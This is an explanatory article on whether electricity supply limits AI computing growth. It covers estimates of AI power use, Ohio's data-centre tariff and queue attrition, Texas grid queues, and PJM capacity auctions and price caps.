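# Electricity supply as a limit on AI growth, AI proliferation and AI takeover

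## What electricity AI needs and when it becomes the limit

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents run on specialised chips. Companies house these chips by the hundred thousand in data centres, which are large buildings, or campuses of them, with their own cooling and electrical equipment. The chips use electricity both to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using vast amounts of text and other data, and to run the trained model to answer requests, which engineers call inference. The largest sites can now draw as much power as a mid-sized city, while the power plants and lines that feed them take years to build.

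Whether that slowness limits AI matters outside the electricity industry. Forecasts of rapid AI progress assume that computing keeps growing. Accounts of AI proliferation (the spread of capable AI to more actors, by release, theft, copying or independent training) assume that those actors can run the AI they have. Accounts of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, assume that a great many chips stay switched on throughout. All of these therefore depend on assumptions about electricity, which are often unstated.

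### Power, energy and the path to the chip

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the total amount it uses. A data centre that constantly draws one gigawatt (GW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor, uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Statistical agencies mostly count energy, because that is what meters record. Grid planners worry more about power. A grid stores very little electricity, so generation has to match use from second to second, and every line and transformer has to be large enough for the highest draw. A region can therefore produce ample energy over a year and still be unable to supply another large customer when demand peaks, such as on a hot August evening.

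A transformer at the power plant raises the electricity's voltage, because high-voltage lines lose less energy as heat. Transmission lines carry the electricity to a substation, where other transformers lower the voltage. The data centre's own equipment lowers it further and supplies power to the racks of servers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that AI chips use about 40% of the power at a leading site running at its peak. The rest goes to other parts of the servers, networking, cooling and losses.

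A site's power may be reported as IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, or as facility power, which covers everything. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by default puts facility power at about 1.2 times IT power for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for most others. Both figures are capacities, the most a site could draw. Epoch AI notes that average use at the sites it follows is typically 60–80% of capacity.

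To join the grid, a large customer applies to the local utility, which studies whether the existing plants and lines could serve it at the worst hour of the year, lists the upgrades it would need, and offers a contract. This is interconnection, and new power plants go through a version of it too. It is slow in comparison with the building work. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy report from the developer of the Claude models, the comparable American figures are four to six years for a utility's approval to connect a new power plant, and more than ten years on average to complete a new transmission project. (The four to six years apply to plants. A data centre that happens to sit where the grid has room can connect much sooner.)

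The difference comes more from who has to agree than from engineering. A data centre stands on one plot, and its builder largely controls the schedule. A long transmission line crosses many properties and often several states, and any landowner or state along the route can delay it. Apart from interconnection, the approvals must generally be in place before construction starts, so Anthropic estimated that a gigawatt-scale training site meant to run by 2028 would need its preconstruction approvals by 2026. American electricity demand also grew by less than 1% a year for two decades, so utilities had little reason to build quickly and little practice at it.

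### How much electricity AI uses in late 2026

Nobody meters AI's electricity separately, so every total is an estimate. Epoch AI estimated it by taking the rated power of all the AI chips that the five largest manufacturers had sold and multiplying by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. This gave about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. That figure is roughly an upper limit, because it assumes that every chip sold is installed and running at full power. The multiplier is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts total power at only "roughly twice" the chips' rated power, which would give about 24 GW for the same chips.

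A fair guess for AI's worldwide power capacity in late 2026 is 50 GW, because two rough estimates give similar answers, though neither is reliable alone. The first uses growth in computing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total AI computing capacity grows 2.6 times a year. If computing per watt rose by 40% over the year, power rose about 1.9 times, from 30 GW to about 55 GW by the end of 2026. The second uses the 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks, which have a combined facility capacity of 20.4 GW. In September, when the list had 86 sites, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 44% of the world's AI computing. If that share is still about right, the world total is around 46 GW. This could be too low, because the tracked sites tend to have newer chips and the rest probably need more power than their share of computing suggests. It could also be too high, because the 13 added sites may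 have raised the share above 44%.

The other method is to model the energy that data centres consume. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) attributes 155 TWh of that to AI-focused data centres. These amounts are 1.5% and 0.5% of the world's electricity. In the United States, data centres use about 5% of the electricity, and AI-focused ones probably use 2%. The two methods roughly agree. Spread over a year, 155 TWh is an average of 18 GW, which is about what one would expect from a stock of chips that roughly doubled to 30 GW during 2025 and drew somewhat less than its full rated power.

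Other estimates differ. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, estimated that data centers use 6% of American electricity and nearly 2% of the world's, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), with charts by Epoch AI, put American AI capacity at just 5 GW in August 2025. Growth over the next four months cannot explain the gap between that figure and 30 GW worldwide, a large share of which is American. Any total for AI alone may be wrong by a factor of two.

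World averages also hide where demand is concentrated. According to Our World in Data, data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* rates the IEA's model the best for global context but less useful for identifying stress on local grids, which is what developers face.

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. Forecasts for 2030 differ. The IEA expects all data centres to use 950 TWh that year and AI-focused ones to triple their use, which means growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. Its 2030 figure for AI-focused data centres is equivalent to an average of 53 GW worldwide. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI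 energy use* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that power requirements have been doubling every year. If that trend held, AI data centres in the US alone could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade.

Some of that gap is the difference between capacity and average draw, but most of it comes from how each forecast treats supply limits. The IEA counts slow grids and short supplies among its reasons for doubting faster growth before 2030, whereas a trend line only extends past growth. The IEA's number may be low. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) covered a newer IEA analysis from November that counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. If developers finish all of them and they draw 70% of capacity, they will use about 307 TWh a year, which is two-thirds of the IEA's earlier figure for all AI-focused sites in 2030.

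The best-known forecast for a nearer date is Anthropic's July 2025 estimate that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028. Anthropic drew on outside forecasts for 2028, including the RAND Corporation's figure of 117 GW for AI worldwide. The United States accounts for almost half of the power that data centres use. Another forecast, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, was 56 GW in the United States for computing equipment alone. Anthropic also expected one leading training run to need a 5 GW data centre in 2028, so a handful of competing companies would need 20–25 GW for training. Many experts expected inference to need at least as much again.

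Anthropic's estimate of the US total has held up well, although the company wanted faster permits and so had a reason to stress the need. If the world has about 50 GW now, around half of it is American, and the doubling continues, the United States will pass 50 GW around the end of 2027. Anthropic's estimate for single sites looks too high, because the largest project on Epoch AI's list for 2028 comes to roughly 3 GW including cooling, though a company might spread one training run over several sites.

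### What makes a constraint binding

Fast growth in electricity use does not by itself show that electricity is holding AI back. If anything it shows that a good deal of power has been forthcoming. AI computing needs chips, buildings, power, skilled workers and money, and at any moment some of these are easier to get than others. The binding constraint is the input that sets the pace: a little more of it would give more AI computing, while a little more of anything else would not. In the simplest case, where every chip needs the same amount of power,

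chips in operation = the smaller of (chips delivered) and (available power ÷ power per chip, with overheads).

When the second quantity is the smaller one, power binds, and further deliveries of chips go into storage.

One test of whether electricity is the limit is to look for finished chips sitting idle. On the BG2 podcast released on 31 October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's problem was no longer the supply of chips. It risked having chips in inventory that it could not plug in, because it lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings complete with power and cooling. This is very strong evidence that chips were not Microsoft's limit that autumn, but weaker evidence that electricity was, because a shell can be delayed by a shortage of electricians or switchgear as well as by the lack of a grid connection. It also concerns only one company. Sales statistics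 cannot show whether chips are sitting idle across the industry, because Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered and ready to install, so its total for world computing would include even a large idle stock.

Another way to test whether electricity is the limit is to ask how much computing power one more megawatt would add. Analysts compare different makes of chip in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak computing speed of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's figures, the Colossus 2 site in Memphis has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents on 1,246 megawatts of IT power, or roughly 1,180 per megawatt. An extra megawatt would therefore bring about 1,180 more H100-equivalents into use if chips of that kind were sitting idle for lack of power, but it would add nothing until more chips arrived if all the existing ones already had power.

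The same question applies to any other input, and in 2026 the answers are mixed. The consultancy Gartner (2026) holds that power availability now constrains AI capacity. The IEA agrees that grid connections are slow but also reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and expects the shortage to last at least through the end of 2027. Under the simple formula, power and memory cannot both limit the same company at the same moment, but they can limit different companies, or the same company in different quarters.

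Operators can also make some substitutions that the formula leaves out. Amazon's New Carlisle site, built around the company's own chips, gets only about 790 H100-equivalents from each megawatt of IT power. A company short of power can therefore buy chips that do more per watt, and one short of chips can keep old, inefficient ones running. A company can also pay to get electricity sooner. Calling power "binding" is therefore of little use without stating how long the shortage would last and what it would cost to relieve. A six-month delay and a six-year delay both count as binding while they last, but they have very different consequences for a forecast.

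### Computing as power times efficiency

How much a shortage of power would slow AI depends on a piece of arithmetic. Total computing speed equals the power supplied multiplied by the computing obtained from each watt. It follows that their yearly growth factors multiply as well:

growth in computing = growth in power × growth in computing per watt.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and that its computing grew around fourfold each year because its hardware also improved. Fourfold computing on threefold power implies about a third more computing per watt each year. That is close to the long-run trend for the chips themselves, whose efficiency doubles about every two years according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

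The power needed for a single training run also depends on the run's length, because a developer can do the same work with less power by taking longer. According to EPRI, the computing used to train the largest models has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. Peak power has grown 2.2 times a year, hardware efficiency about 1.4 times and the length of runs 1.25 to 1.5 times, which together account for the growth in computing (2.2 × 1.4 × 1.36 ≈ 4.2). Runs now exceed 100 days, and EPRI expects their length to grow by only 10–20% a year, partly because a company that trains for too long falls behind its competitors. For training computing to keep growing at its old pace, power would therefore have to grow about 2.6 times a year, up from 2.2.

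If AI's electricity use were frozen at today's level, computing would still grow, but only as fast as efficiency improves, by 40% a year. After five years there would be 5.4 times as much computing as now, compared with about 119 times as much if computing kept growing at its recent pace of 2.6 times a year.

Under a fixed power budget, computing capacity would grow by less than 40% a year at first, because the 40% trend describes only the newest chips and an operator can switch on a new chip only by switching off an old one. An operator that each year gives a fifth of its power to chips 1.4 times as efficient as the rest gains 8% in the first year. To grow faster, it would have to scrap machines that still work. Operators can also save some power elsewhere, but those savings are one-time gains. For example, a site that cut the ratio of its total power to its IT power from 1.4 to 1.2 could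 run about 17% more equipment.

Better algorithms are a separate and possibly larger source of growth, because they let a developer reach a given level of ability with less computing. Estimates of the gain vary widely. A summary of Epoch AI data on the website Aigazine gives central values of between three and eight times a year from one group of researchers and about ten times from another. At the low end, the "effective" computing available for training would still quadruple every year with no new power (1.4 × 3 = 4.2), assuming the old chips were replaced at once. The IEA finds something similar for the use of models, with the energy per AI task recently falling at least tenfold a year from hardware and software together.

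Power still matters despite these gains, because they measure how efficiently a company can repeat what was already possible, not how capable its models are. Users have also moved on to tasks that need more energy. The IEA reports that reasoning, video and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text. Discovering better algorithms also takes computing. Ostrovsky notes that AI companies use many times more computing on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models than on final training runs. If the power supply stopped growing, experiments would compete with paying customers for the same chips, and algorithmic progress would very likely slow too. Nobody knows by how much, though it matters a lot for any forecast in which AI systems do the research.

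### The disagreement over power

People working from much the same figures disagree about whether power is the main limit now. Anthropic warned in 2025 that the United States was not on track, and expected infrastructure to start significantly limiting AI operations there by 2028, while Nadella and Gartner's analysts said there was already a shortage. Others see the problem as connecting to the grid rather than generating electricity. The IEA reports that American developers are planning their own gas plants because grid connections are slow, although most would prefer to use the grid. Epoch AI's researchers are the least worried. A December 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* is subtitled "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think". Their main reason is that electricity costs little compared with the chips it runs, so a company that can afford the chips will find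 a way to pay for the power. But Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch AI, also says that grid connections have delayed companies. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long the delays last and how much it costs to get around them, which varies a great deal from place to place.

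## Ohio: which requests for grid power are real

In March 2023 AEP Ohio, the state's largest electricity utility, stopped agreeing to connect new data centres. By the summer of 2025, 50 customers were waiting with requests for 30 GW, according to *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026). In recent years all of AEP Ohio's existing customers together had drawn between 8 and 10.5 GW at the busiest hour, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). Data centre developers were therefore asking for about three times as much power as all existing customers used at the busiest hour.

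If those requests were real, AI's demand for electricity far exceeded supply. But a request costs very little compared with a data centre, so some developers might have requested power they would never use. Ohio provides unusually good evidence on this because the utility raised the price of staying in the queue in stages and reported how many gigawatts of requests remained after each increase.

### The pause and the tariff

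The pause lasted 28 months. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), a critical brief from a free-market think tank, notes that AEP Ohio imposed it without prior approval from the state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio. In July 2025, after hearings the previous winter, the commission approved a special tariff (a schedule of prices and conditions for electricity service) for new data centres of 25 megawatts (MW) or more.

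The main condition in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* is that a large data centre must pay each month for at least 85% of the capacity in its contract, even if it uses less. A 500 MW site, for example, pays for at least 425 MW. (Sites below about 117 MW get a slightly lower minimum.) The contract lasts for a ramp-up period of up to four years and then another eight years. During the ramp-up, the contracted capacity can start at half the final amount. Unless a customer has both a strong credit rating and plenty of cash, it must also put up collateral worth half of its minimum charges for the whole term.

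A customer cannot end the contract until five years after the ramp-up, and must then pay an exit fee of three years' minimum charges. Exactly three years of the contract remain at that point, so the fee equals what the customer would have owed by staying.

The commission singled out data centres because, according to its order as quoted by EPRI, they bring "systematic, data center industry-wide risks". If a utility builds lines for a data centre that never opens, its other customers pay for them. The commission's staff and the state's consumer advocate backed the tariff. Technology companies wanted shorter contracts and a more flexible ramp-up. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association has appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court, partly because it fears that utilities will single out other industries next.

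AEP Ohio no longer has a general pause on connecting new data centres. *Power Is the First AI Policy* (Kennedy, 2026) stated in June that the utility "has paused all new data center interconnections", but the tariff had ended the pause almost a year earlier, and the utility has signed many contracts since then. Local governments can still refuse a project. The village of Lordstown banned new data centres days after a developer submitted a plan for one, and the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously declined to make the village consider the plan (Law360, *Ohio Justices Say Moratorium Ends Data Center Site Plan*).

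### How a request becomes a connection

AEP Ohio's procedure has the same basic stages as most others, with firmer deadlines:

1. **Application.** The developer names a site that it owns, leases or has an option to buy, and states how much power it wants and how quickly its use will grow. It has 45 days to pay a study fee of $10,000 to $100,000.
2. **System study.** Engineers add the data centre to a computer model of the grid at its busiest and look for lines and transformers that it would overload. AEP Ohio aims to take 45 days, or 60 if the regional transmission network needs upgrades.
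3. **Upgrade cost.** The utility tells the developer what it would have to build, what that would cost and roughly when service could start. It groups together customers who depend on the same regional upgrade.
4. **Agreement.** The developer has 60 days to sign two documents. In a letter of agreement it promises to repay all the building costs if it cancels, or delays by more than a year. An electric service agreement contains the minimum payments.
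5. **Construction.** The utility builds the local equipment. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, plans any regional lines. Service starts when everything is in place.

The first four steps took less than seven months in Ohio. The tariff took effect on 23 July 2025, and AEP Ohio reported the signed contracts to the commission on 12 February 2026. Construction takes far longer. PJM approved a major new transmission project for the Columbus area the same month. AEP Ohio's parent company, American Electric Power (AEP), told PJM in its *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025) that it expected the new data centres to begin drawing power in 2031 and their demand to grow through 2035. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks* gives in-service dates by 2030 for the data centres with signed contracts. On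 either date, a developer that asked for power early in the pause will have waited about seven years.

Elsewhere, getting an agreement to connect to the grid can also take years. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) gives a median of 34 months from first request to agreement for power plants that signed in 2023. Power plants wait in a separate queue from large users, so this is only a rough guide to how long a data centre would wait.

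### What was left of the 30 GW

| Stage | What the developer had to commit | Capacity remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Request in the queue | Little or nothing | More than 30 GW |
| Formal study | Control of a site and a fee of up to $100,000 | 13.0 GW |
| Signed contract | Minimum payments for up to 12 years, plus collateral | 5.6 GW |

Developers dropped more than half of the capacity they had requested when they had to pay for a study. The fee is tiny for an industry in which one site, the 1.2 GW Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost well over $40 billion, according to Works in Progress. A developer that will not risk $100,000 and show that it controls a site is very unlikely to build there soon.

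The second drop is harder to interpret. The 13 GW came from 36 sites whose developers had land and had paid, yet 57% of it went unsigned. AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out "more speculative or uncertain" projects. But by then the developers had also learned the price and when they would get power. Some may have had customers and money but decided that power around 2030 was too late, or that they could get better terms in another state. The Buckeye Institute thinks the tariff penalises promising customers. The signed total is the capacity developers would buy in Ohio on those terms, which could be well below what they would have bought with quicker service.

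The 5.6 GW excludes another 12.2 GW that developers in AEP Ohio's territory had contracted for before the tariff, for a total of 17.9 GW. Those earlier customers keep their older terms for now, so about two-thirds of the contracted capacity has never had to meet the new requirements.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association (2026), whose members would help pay for any overbuilding, disputes the success story. It says that the 30 GW was a figure for the media, never an AEP planning forecast, and that the tariff raises the forecast AEP gives PJM by over 40% for each data centre. The arithmetic supports the second claim. Before the tariff, AEP counted unsigned requests at 60% of the capacity requested, the minimum that its Ohio customers then had to pay for. It now counts them at the new minimum of 85%, which is 42% more. A higher minimum bill gives customers a reason to ask for less spare capacity,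 which would justify some increase, but it does not make a given building use 42% more electricity.

AEP's filing shows that such a forecast can quickly prove too high. In September 2025 AEP took the 13.0 GW of requests whose developers had paid for studies, multiplied it by 85%, and added the resulting 11.1 GW to its long-term forecast. Five months later developers had signed for 5.6 GW, or 4.8 GW by the same method. AEP Ohio has since told the commission that PJM's transmission planning will use the lower amount.

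### Why queues fill up with doubtful projects

Developers have good reasons to ask for more power than they need. If the wait for a connection is long and unpredictable and applying is nearly free, it makes sense to apply in several places and keep whichever connection comes first. A company that wants one 500 MW site can easily end up requesting 2 GW across four utilities. McKinsey's *Powering AI* describes another group, early-stage developers who try to secure a connection before selling the project to a richer company that will build it. McKinsey thinks most of them are acting in good faith, but several may be chasing the same tenant.

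These requests slow down the serious ones, because each study depends on the projects ahead of it. Suppose a substation has 300 MW to spare. One developer asks for 250 MW, and a second then asks for 200 MW. The engineers assume the first project will go ahead, so they tell the second developer that its project needs a new line. If the first developer withdraws, the second no longer needs the line and the engineers have to redo the study. A withdrawal can also raise other projects' costs if the project that left was going to pay for an upgrade they need. Works in Progress gives an extreme case from the power plant queue, in which a restudy raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million when the farm was already running.

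Longer waits encourage developers to apply early and often, which makes the waits even longer. Grid operators have tried to break this cycle by studying projects in groups, so that one withdrawal matters less, and by demanding deposits. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a fast lane, arguing that developers know better than officials whether their projects will succeed. Ohio's tariff is a little like such an auction, but with a fixed price.

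### Texas and the other queues

Texas has let its queue grow much longer. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that provides about 90% of the state's electricity. In October 2025 it had 143.5 GW of data centres seeking connection. By June 2026 ERCOT (2026) was tracking about 474 GW of large loads, around 90% of them data centres, so data centre requests had roughly tripled in eight months. The queue is more than five times the highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid, which ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) gives as 85.5 GW, in August 2023.

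Companies only had to fill out an information form to join the queue, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* reports that ERCOT's own officials warned their board in June against reading much into the total. A compilation of ERCOT's slides, lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, found that in March 2026 ERCOT had approved 9.0 GW to switch on and had observed 3.9 GW operating. The operating load was less than 1% of the queue, but most of the requests were too recent for anyone to have built anything.

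ERCOT is now copying part of Ohio's approach. It used to study projects one at a time, in a system built for 40 to 50 of them, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. In July 2026 it began studying them in batches, and the first batch takes only projects that already have land and financing. A Texas law also orders the state's utility commission to make large users disclose duplicate requests within Texas, with rules due by December 2026, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Developers would not have to disclose requests they had also made in Ohio.

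If 19% of the Texas data centre requests remained, as in Ohio, they would total about 80 GW, nearly as much as the state's record demand. Even that looks too high for this decade, because McKinsey expects data centres to add about 120 GW of demand across the whole United States by 2030. It estimates that requests nationwide total nine times that amount.

Signed contracts predict demand better than requests do, but they also overstate it. McKinsey counts twice as much capacity in contracted and high-confidence projects as it expects to see in 2030. For example, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) reports that AEP's contracted large loads had reached 84 GW by October 2026, more than the roughly 50 GW of capacity that AI has worldwide. The latest increase, of 22%, came mainly from one 10.4 GW data centre that SB Energy is developing in Ohio.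 This is probably the Piketon project that President Trump announced in April (WYSU, 2026). It would need about as much power as all of AEP Ohio's customers have drawn at their peak.

"Contracted" also covers promises of different strength. Utility Dive reported in February that AEP had 36 GW in Texas backed by letters of agreement, and another 20 GW elsewhere backed by either letters or service agreements. In Ohio a letter commits the customer only to repaying building costs, which is much less than 12 years of minimum payments. The neighbouring utility group FirstEnergy had far less contracted data centre demand, about 7.9 GW in October 2026, which was nearly double the January figure, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *FirstEnergy Q3 2026* (2026).

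### What this means for forecasts

Utilities forecast well over short periods. PJM (2026) compared the large loads it had forecast for July 2025 with what they drew at that month's peak. Large loads in AEP's zone drew 1,726 MW, close to the 1,761 MW forecast. In the zone of Dominion, which serves much of Virginia's data centre cluster, they drew 5,563 MW, 12% more than the 4,970 MW forecast. Across PJM the total was about 6% above the forecast. But a forecast made for the same year mostly concerns buildings that already exist or are nearly finished, so these results are little guide to the accuracy of forecasts for 2035.

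Long-range forecasts have to include projects that exist only on paper, so queues can distort them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which monitors the reliability of the continent's grids, expects summer peak demand to grow by more than 224 GW over ten years. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, notes that this is 69% more growth than NERC projected a year earlier, so the ten-year outlook rose by about 90 GW in one year. ERCOT's preliminary forecast from April 2026 has Texas reaching 368 GW in 2032, with more than 250 GW of that from large loads. Texas alone would then add more demand in six years than NERC expects from all of North America in ten. The two forecasts cannot both be right, and the Texas one is far less believable.

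Such forecasts can be checked by asking whether anyone could pay for all the data centres. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents that state's utility customers, compared estimates of American data centre spending in 2024 and 2025 with the large loads that utilities had asked PJM to include in its forecast. National spending fell far short of what it would take to build the data centres behind those requests. The gap has probably narrowed, because the largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 50% a year, but national spending must also cover projects outside PJM, and other regions have long queues too.

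Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory bases its estimates on the servers and chips that companies install, which avoids the queue problem. Its 2024 report estimated that data centres would use between 6.7% and 12% of American electricity in 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023. People often quote only the upper figure. The laboratory's more recent projection, as Osmonbekov reports it, is nearly 12% by 2030, close to the old upper figure but two years later. The middle of the old range still looks reasonable for 2028. If the present share of about 5% grew at McKinsey's rate of 27% a year from 2025, it would reach about 10% by 2028, or slightly less after allowing for growth in other electricity use.

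Among projects already under way, roughly half seem likely to miss their dates. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that only 50–60% of planned data centre capacity will come online as planned. By contrast, in Osmonbekov's article, Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh predicts that 50–60% of projects will be *delayed* beyond the one or two years that companies hope for. Kennedy reports that nearly half of the 12 GW planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. These figures don't apply to a raw queue, where the share that survives is much lower. AI forecasts also depend heavily on whether the missing half is late or cancelled. If it all arrives two years late, then under steady growth computing capacity reaches each level two years later, but if developers cancel it and nobody replaces it,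 capacity stays permanently lower.

Planning for demand that never comes is expensive. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* describes a public power agency in Washington State that started building five nuclear plants because forecasters assumed that two decades of 7% annual growth in demand would continue. The agency finished one plant and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983, and some customers are still paying for the unfinished reactors.

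Although the queue is inflated, McKinsey still projects a national shortfall of 30–55 GW by 2030 after discounting most requests. It expects demand to grow by 120 GW. To meet that growth, it counts about 40 GW of spare generating capacity and 100 GW of committed new plants, minus 50–75 GW of retirements. McKinsey therefore considers underbuilding the greater near-term risk for the power industry. This seems right for AI companies too, because a surplus of power would mostly cost them money, while a shortage would leave chips idle.

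The pause in central Ohio probably did not slow AI much. Developers with existing contracts could keep building, and those without could go elsewhere. AI's total power capacity kept roughly doubling each year during the pause. A local shortage mainly changes where companies build, as long as other places have spare grid capacity. Building elsewhere becomes harder when a shortage covers a whole regional grid.

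## PJM: capacity prices, household bills and the votes of 2026

PJM's grid, which includes AEP Ohio's territory and serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, has that kind of shortage, at least on paper. In auctions in December 2025 and July 2026, PJM could not buy as much future power supply as its reliability standard requires. The December shortfall was the first across the whole grid. The auctions covered the years starting in June 2027 and June 2028, so nobody has yet gone without electricity because of the shortfalls. However, customers began paying sharply higher prices in June 2025.

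### How the auction works

A capacity market pays power plants to be available in a future year, separately from the electricity they sell. PJM has one because some plants run only when demand is highest and could not cover their costs from those few hours. PJM normally buys capacity at auction three years ahead, but it held the last two auctions less than two years ahead. Plant owners offer capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers. Every accepted plant gets the same price, including old plants that would have stayed open for much less. Utilities and other electricity retailers pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

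PJM decides how much capacity to buy by forecasting peak demand and adding a reserve. It sets the reserve by simulating 40,300 years of weather, demand and breakdowns to find the margin at which supply would fall short on one day in ten years. For 2028/29 that margin is 20% above the forecast peak. Plants break down, and gas plants did badly in the severe winter storms of 2014 and 2022, so PJM credits each type of plant with only part of its full output. The auction results are given in these credited megawatts.

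Most customers pay fixed rates and have no reason to use less during a shortage, so PJM uses a demand curve to decide on their behalf what extra reliability is worth. According to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, PJM pays its maximum price when supply is 99% of the requirement or less, half the maximum at 101.5%, and nothing at 106%. The price therefore falls from the maximum to zero over only about 10 GW of supply, roughly what all of AEP Ohio's customers draw at the busiest hour.

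A small shortage therefore raises the price a lot. Suppose supply is fixed and new data centres raise the requirement by 1%, or about 1.5 GW. On the steep part of the curve, the price rises by a fifth of the maximum. If the maximum is about $555 per megawatt per day, as in PJM's simulation of the latest auction without a price cap, the increase is $111. PJM pays the higher price on all 138 GW it buys, so the total cost rises by about $5.6 billion a year.

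New suppliers respond more slowly to a price increase like that in PJM than in most markets, so they take longer to limit it. Lahvis and colleagues cite a finding that new gas projects took an average of 7.4 years to get from application to grid connection agreement. A plant that applied because of a high price would therefore typically get its agreement years after the auction that set the price.

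### Five auctions

The figures below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) and its earlier auction results. Each supply year starts in June.

| Supply year | Price per MW per day | Total | Negotiated price cap | PJM's simulated price without the cap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | None | – | None |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | None | – | None |
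| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $329.17 | $388.57 | None |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $333.44 | $529.80 | 6,517 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $325.00 | $554.72 | 6,831 MW |

The largest jump in the cost of PJM's capacity, from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion between one supply year and the next, happened without any shortfall. The reserve PJM bought fell only from 20.4% to 18.5%, still above the target. Data centres had raised the demand forecast, and PJM had adopted a stricter method of crediting plants, which reduced the capacity they could sell.

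Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania then complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity. The resulting settlement capped the price at about $325 and set a floor of about $175. FERC extended both in April 2026, so they also apply to the next auction, for 2029/30, which PJM has scheduled for December 2026. All three auctions held under the cap have cleared at the cap, so the scarcity of capacity now shows only in the simulated prices, which have kept rising.

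According to PJM's simulation, the latest auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the price cap, $13.3 billion more than it did, and secured only 77 MW of additional capacity. That capacity figure may be too low, because PJM used the offers that owners made knowing about the cap, and some might have offered more plants at a higher price. But 77 MW is so little that the cap has probably hardly reduced supply in the short run. Almost every plant that could sell capacity for 2028/29 was already selling it.

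The cap's long-run effect is harder to judge. The latest auction brought in just 525 MW from new plants and upgrades, although the price was 11 times that of 2024/25. Lahvis and colleagues report that the cost of building an efficient gas plant has roughly doubled or tripled, to about $3,000 per kilowatt by some estimates. The consultancy Brattle estimated that a new gas plant would need from under $200 to over $500 per megawatt per day from the capacity market, on top of what it earns from selling electricity. If the upper end is right, the cap is too low to make such a plant worth building. Each auction also sets the price for only one year, while investors need decades to recover the cost of a plant.

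PJM calls this problem a "credibility trap". High prices are supposed to persuade investors to build, but they also lead politicians to intervene, and investors will not rely on high prices if they expect intervention. Most capacity payments go to existing plants. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, projected that new supply would get only 7% of the $163 billion in payments through 2033.

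The shortfall of 6,831 MW means that PJM has bought a reserve of 14.7% instead of 20%, not that it expects blackouts in 2028. PJM (2026) describes the consequence as "slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk". PJM's *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* (2026) attributes the first of the two shortfalls to a "transition gap" in which demand has temporarily grown faster than anyone can build.

### The emergency purchase

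To fill the gap, PJM planned a one-time "backstop" purchase of 6.8 GW from new power sources, at a price fixed for 15 years instead of one. It planned to take offers from 30 September to 21 October 2026. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reported that FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and that PJM then postponed the purchase. On 29 October, PJM filed a new version that divides the costs differently. PJM now hopes to start on 1 March 2027 and will recalculate how much to buy, according to *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026).

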